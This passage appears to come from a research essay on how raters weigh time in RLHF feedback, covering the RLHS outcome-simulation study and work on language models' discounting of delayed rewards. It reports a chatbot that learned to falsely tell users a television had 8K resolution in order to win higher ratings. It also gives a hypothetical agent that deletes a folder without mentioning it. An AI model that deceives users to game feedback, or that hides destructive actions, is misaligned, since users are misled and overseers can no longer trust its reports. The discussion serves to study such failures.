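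With agents, the rater may not see the intermediate steps. Rafailov and colleagues describe agents that browse the web and collect information before answering, and whose users judge only the final output. If such an agent deletes a folder at step 12 and doesn't mention it, the user will rate the output higher than the sum of the ratings they would give the steps. The gap comes from missing information, so it isn't evidence of how the user weighs events.

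### Judging advice after its consequences

The most important effects of a conversation may come after it ends. A customer who asks a chatbot to recommend a television finds out later whether the advice was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared feedback given straight after a conversation with feedback given once the rater knows the outcome.

The simulations covered advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Only the chatbot could see the features of the three options, so the user had to ask about them before choosing one or none. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing an option that lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable choice scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so a user who paid $500 when a suitable option was available for $400 scored 0.8.

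A large language model played both the user and the rater, and supplied 11,000 comparisons for each task. In the shopping task, training on immediate feedback steadily raised satisfaction while the true value of the user's choices fell below zero. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when none of the three did. Liang and colleagues then showed the rater a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for feedback. With this method, satisfaction and true value rose together, and true value became positive. They also report that this method improved both in a study with human participants.

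This complicates the case for the regret model. People judging the van's routes could see the map, so it helped that they looked beyond the end of the segment. But a customer's view of the future comes partly from the chatbot. If the rater also counts the value of what comes next, and the chatbot can inflate the rater's estimate of it, training will reward the chatbot for doing so. Training would reward this less if the rater counted only what happened in the conversation.

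Showing the rater the outcome extends the segment and leaves less to imagine. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcome doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user, because the chatbot then can't raise its score by distorting the outcome. A poor simulation could still train the chatbot to behave badly, but it wouldn't specifically reward deception.

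Their definition of the user's true interests keeps the familiar assumption of a sum of rewards for states and actions with a constant discount. The experiments don't test this assumption, since each shopper makes one choice and learns one result. Advice on a pension or a course of medical treatment would test it, because the good and bad effects arrive years apart.

### AI raters and the value of waiting

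Language models now supply many preference labels. According to Nikulkov, the labels usually come from people, a carefully prompted language model, or both. An AI rater might have time preferences of its own, or it might fail to imitate those of the people it stands in for. Studies of how language models choose between sooner and later payments seem to have conflicting results.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as the $1,000. If that was $2,000 after a year, money a year away had a weight of 0.5. They fitted an exponential curve and a hyperbolic curve to these weights. The hyperbolic curve matched GPT-4o's choices closely, but the exponential curve did not. As model size increased, the hyperbolic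 fit improved and the exponential fit got worse.

Mazeika and colleagues' inference that larger models give considerable weight to the future doesn't follow from the shape of the discount curve. A hyperbolic discount with k = 1 per month leaves a reward with 8% of its weight after a year, while an exponential discount of 1% per month leaves it with 89%.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found stranger behaviour in small models that reason before they answer. In one with 4 billion parameters, the compensation required for a delay fell as the delay grew, the reverse of discounting. In a version with 8 billion parameters, it rose, as it does in people, but the model hardly discounted over short delays.

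Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a standard 27-item questionnaire that measures how steeply people discount delayed rewards. The discount rate, k, was about 0.013 per day for people and below 0.005 for the models. At those rates, a reward 30 days away retains 72% of its value for a person and at least 87% for a model. When asked to reason step by step, a model with 4 billion parameters became more impatient and one with 8 billion became more patient.

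They also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, for a purpose with a deadline one to five years away. Only the smaller sum would arrive in time. The 4-billion-parameter model they studied most closely chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended largely on which option was presented first. Only frontier models available through their developers' paid services, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, gave sensible answers in 95% to 100% of cases.

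| Study | What the researchers fitted | Could it tell a hyperbola from an exponential? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Both curves, to estimated weights | Yes | Hyperbola fits better in larger models |
| Tak and colleagues | A surface with straight contours, to delay and premium | No | Wrong direction at 4 billion parameters, weak discounting at 8 billion |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | A hyperbolic rate, from a questionnaire | No | Models more patient than people, and unstable |

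These results conflict less than they appear to. Mazeika and colleagues left models without a consistent curve out of their main analysis, so they might have excluded a model like the smaller one in Tak and colleagues' study. The other two studies looked mainly at small models and measured the direction and rate of discounting instead of its shape. Most plausibly, small models have no stable time preference, while larger ones are more consistent and discount roughly hyperbolically, though how patient they are is less clear.

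A hyperbolic discount curve may not reflect a preference. Enke and colleagues found most of the same curve when people valued shrinking payments that involved no delay. Researchers could give language models the same task. If a model produced the curve there, the cause would be rough arithmetic or imitation of human answers rather than impatience.

Answering these questions is also very different from labelling. The model chooses which payment it would prefer, while an AI rater judges text for somebody else, usually under written criteria. A model might discount money steeply and still give the first and last paragraphs of an answer equal weight. The sensitivity to order that Rios-Sialer and colleagues found is a more immediate concern, because one answer comes first in every comparison. Mazeika and colleagues dealt with it by asking each question in both orders and pooling the answers. Engineers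 can do the same with labels.

AI raters may have an advantage over people because a language model that starts each comparison afresh has no earlier examples to influence its choice. Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, that people's preferences shift as they label many examples in a row, although model fitting treats the examples as independent. Each of their choices then depends on earlier examples that no state includes.

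Engineers could also use the test suggested for human raters to measure how an AI rater weights time, with a mistake in a transcript as the event. A model could make a few thousand such comparisons cheaply, whereas paying people to make them would be expensive. The estimate would hold only for that model and prompt, so engineers would need to repeat the test if either changed.
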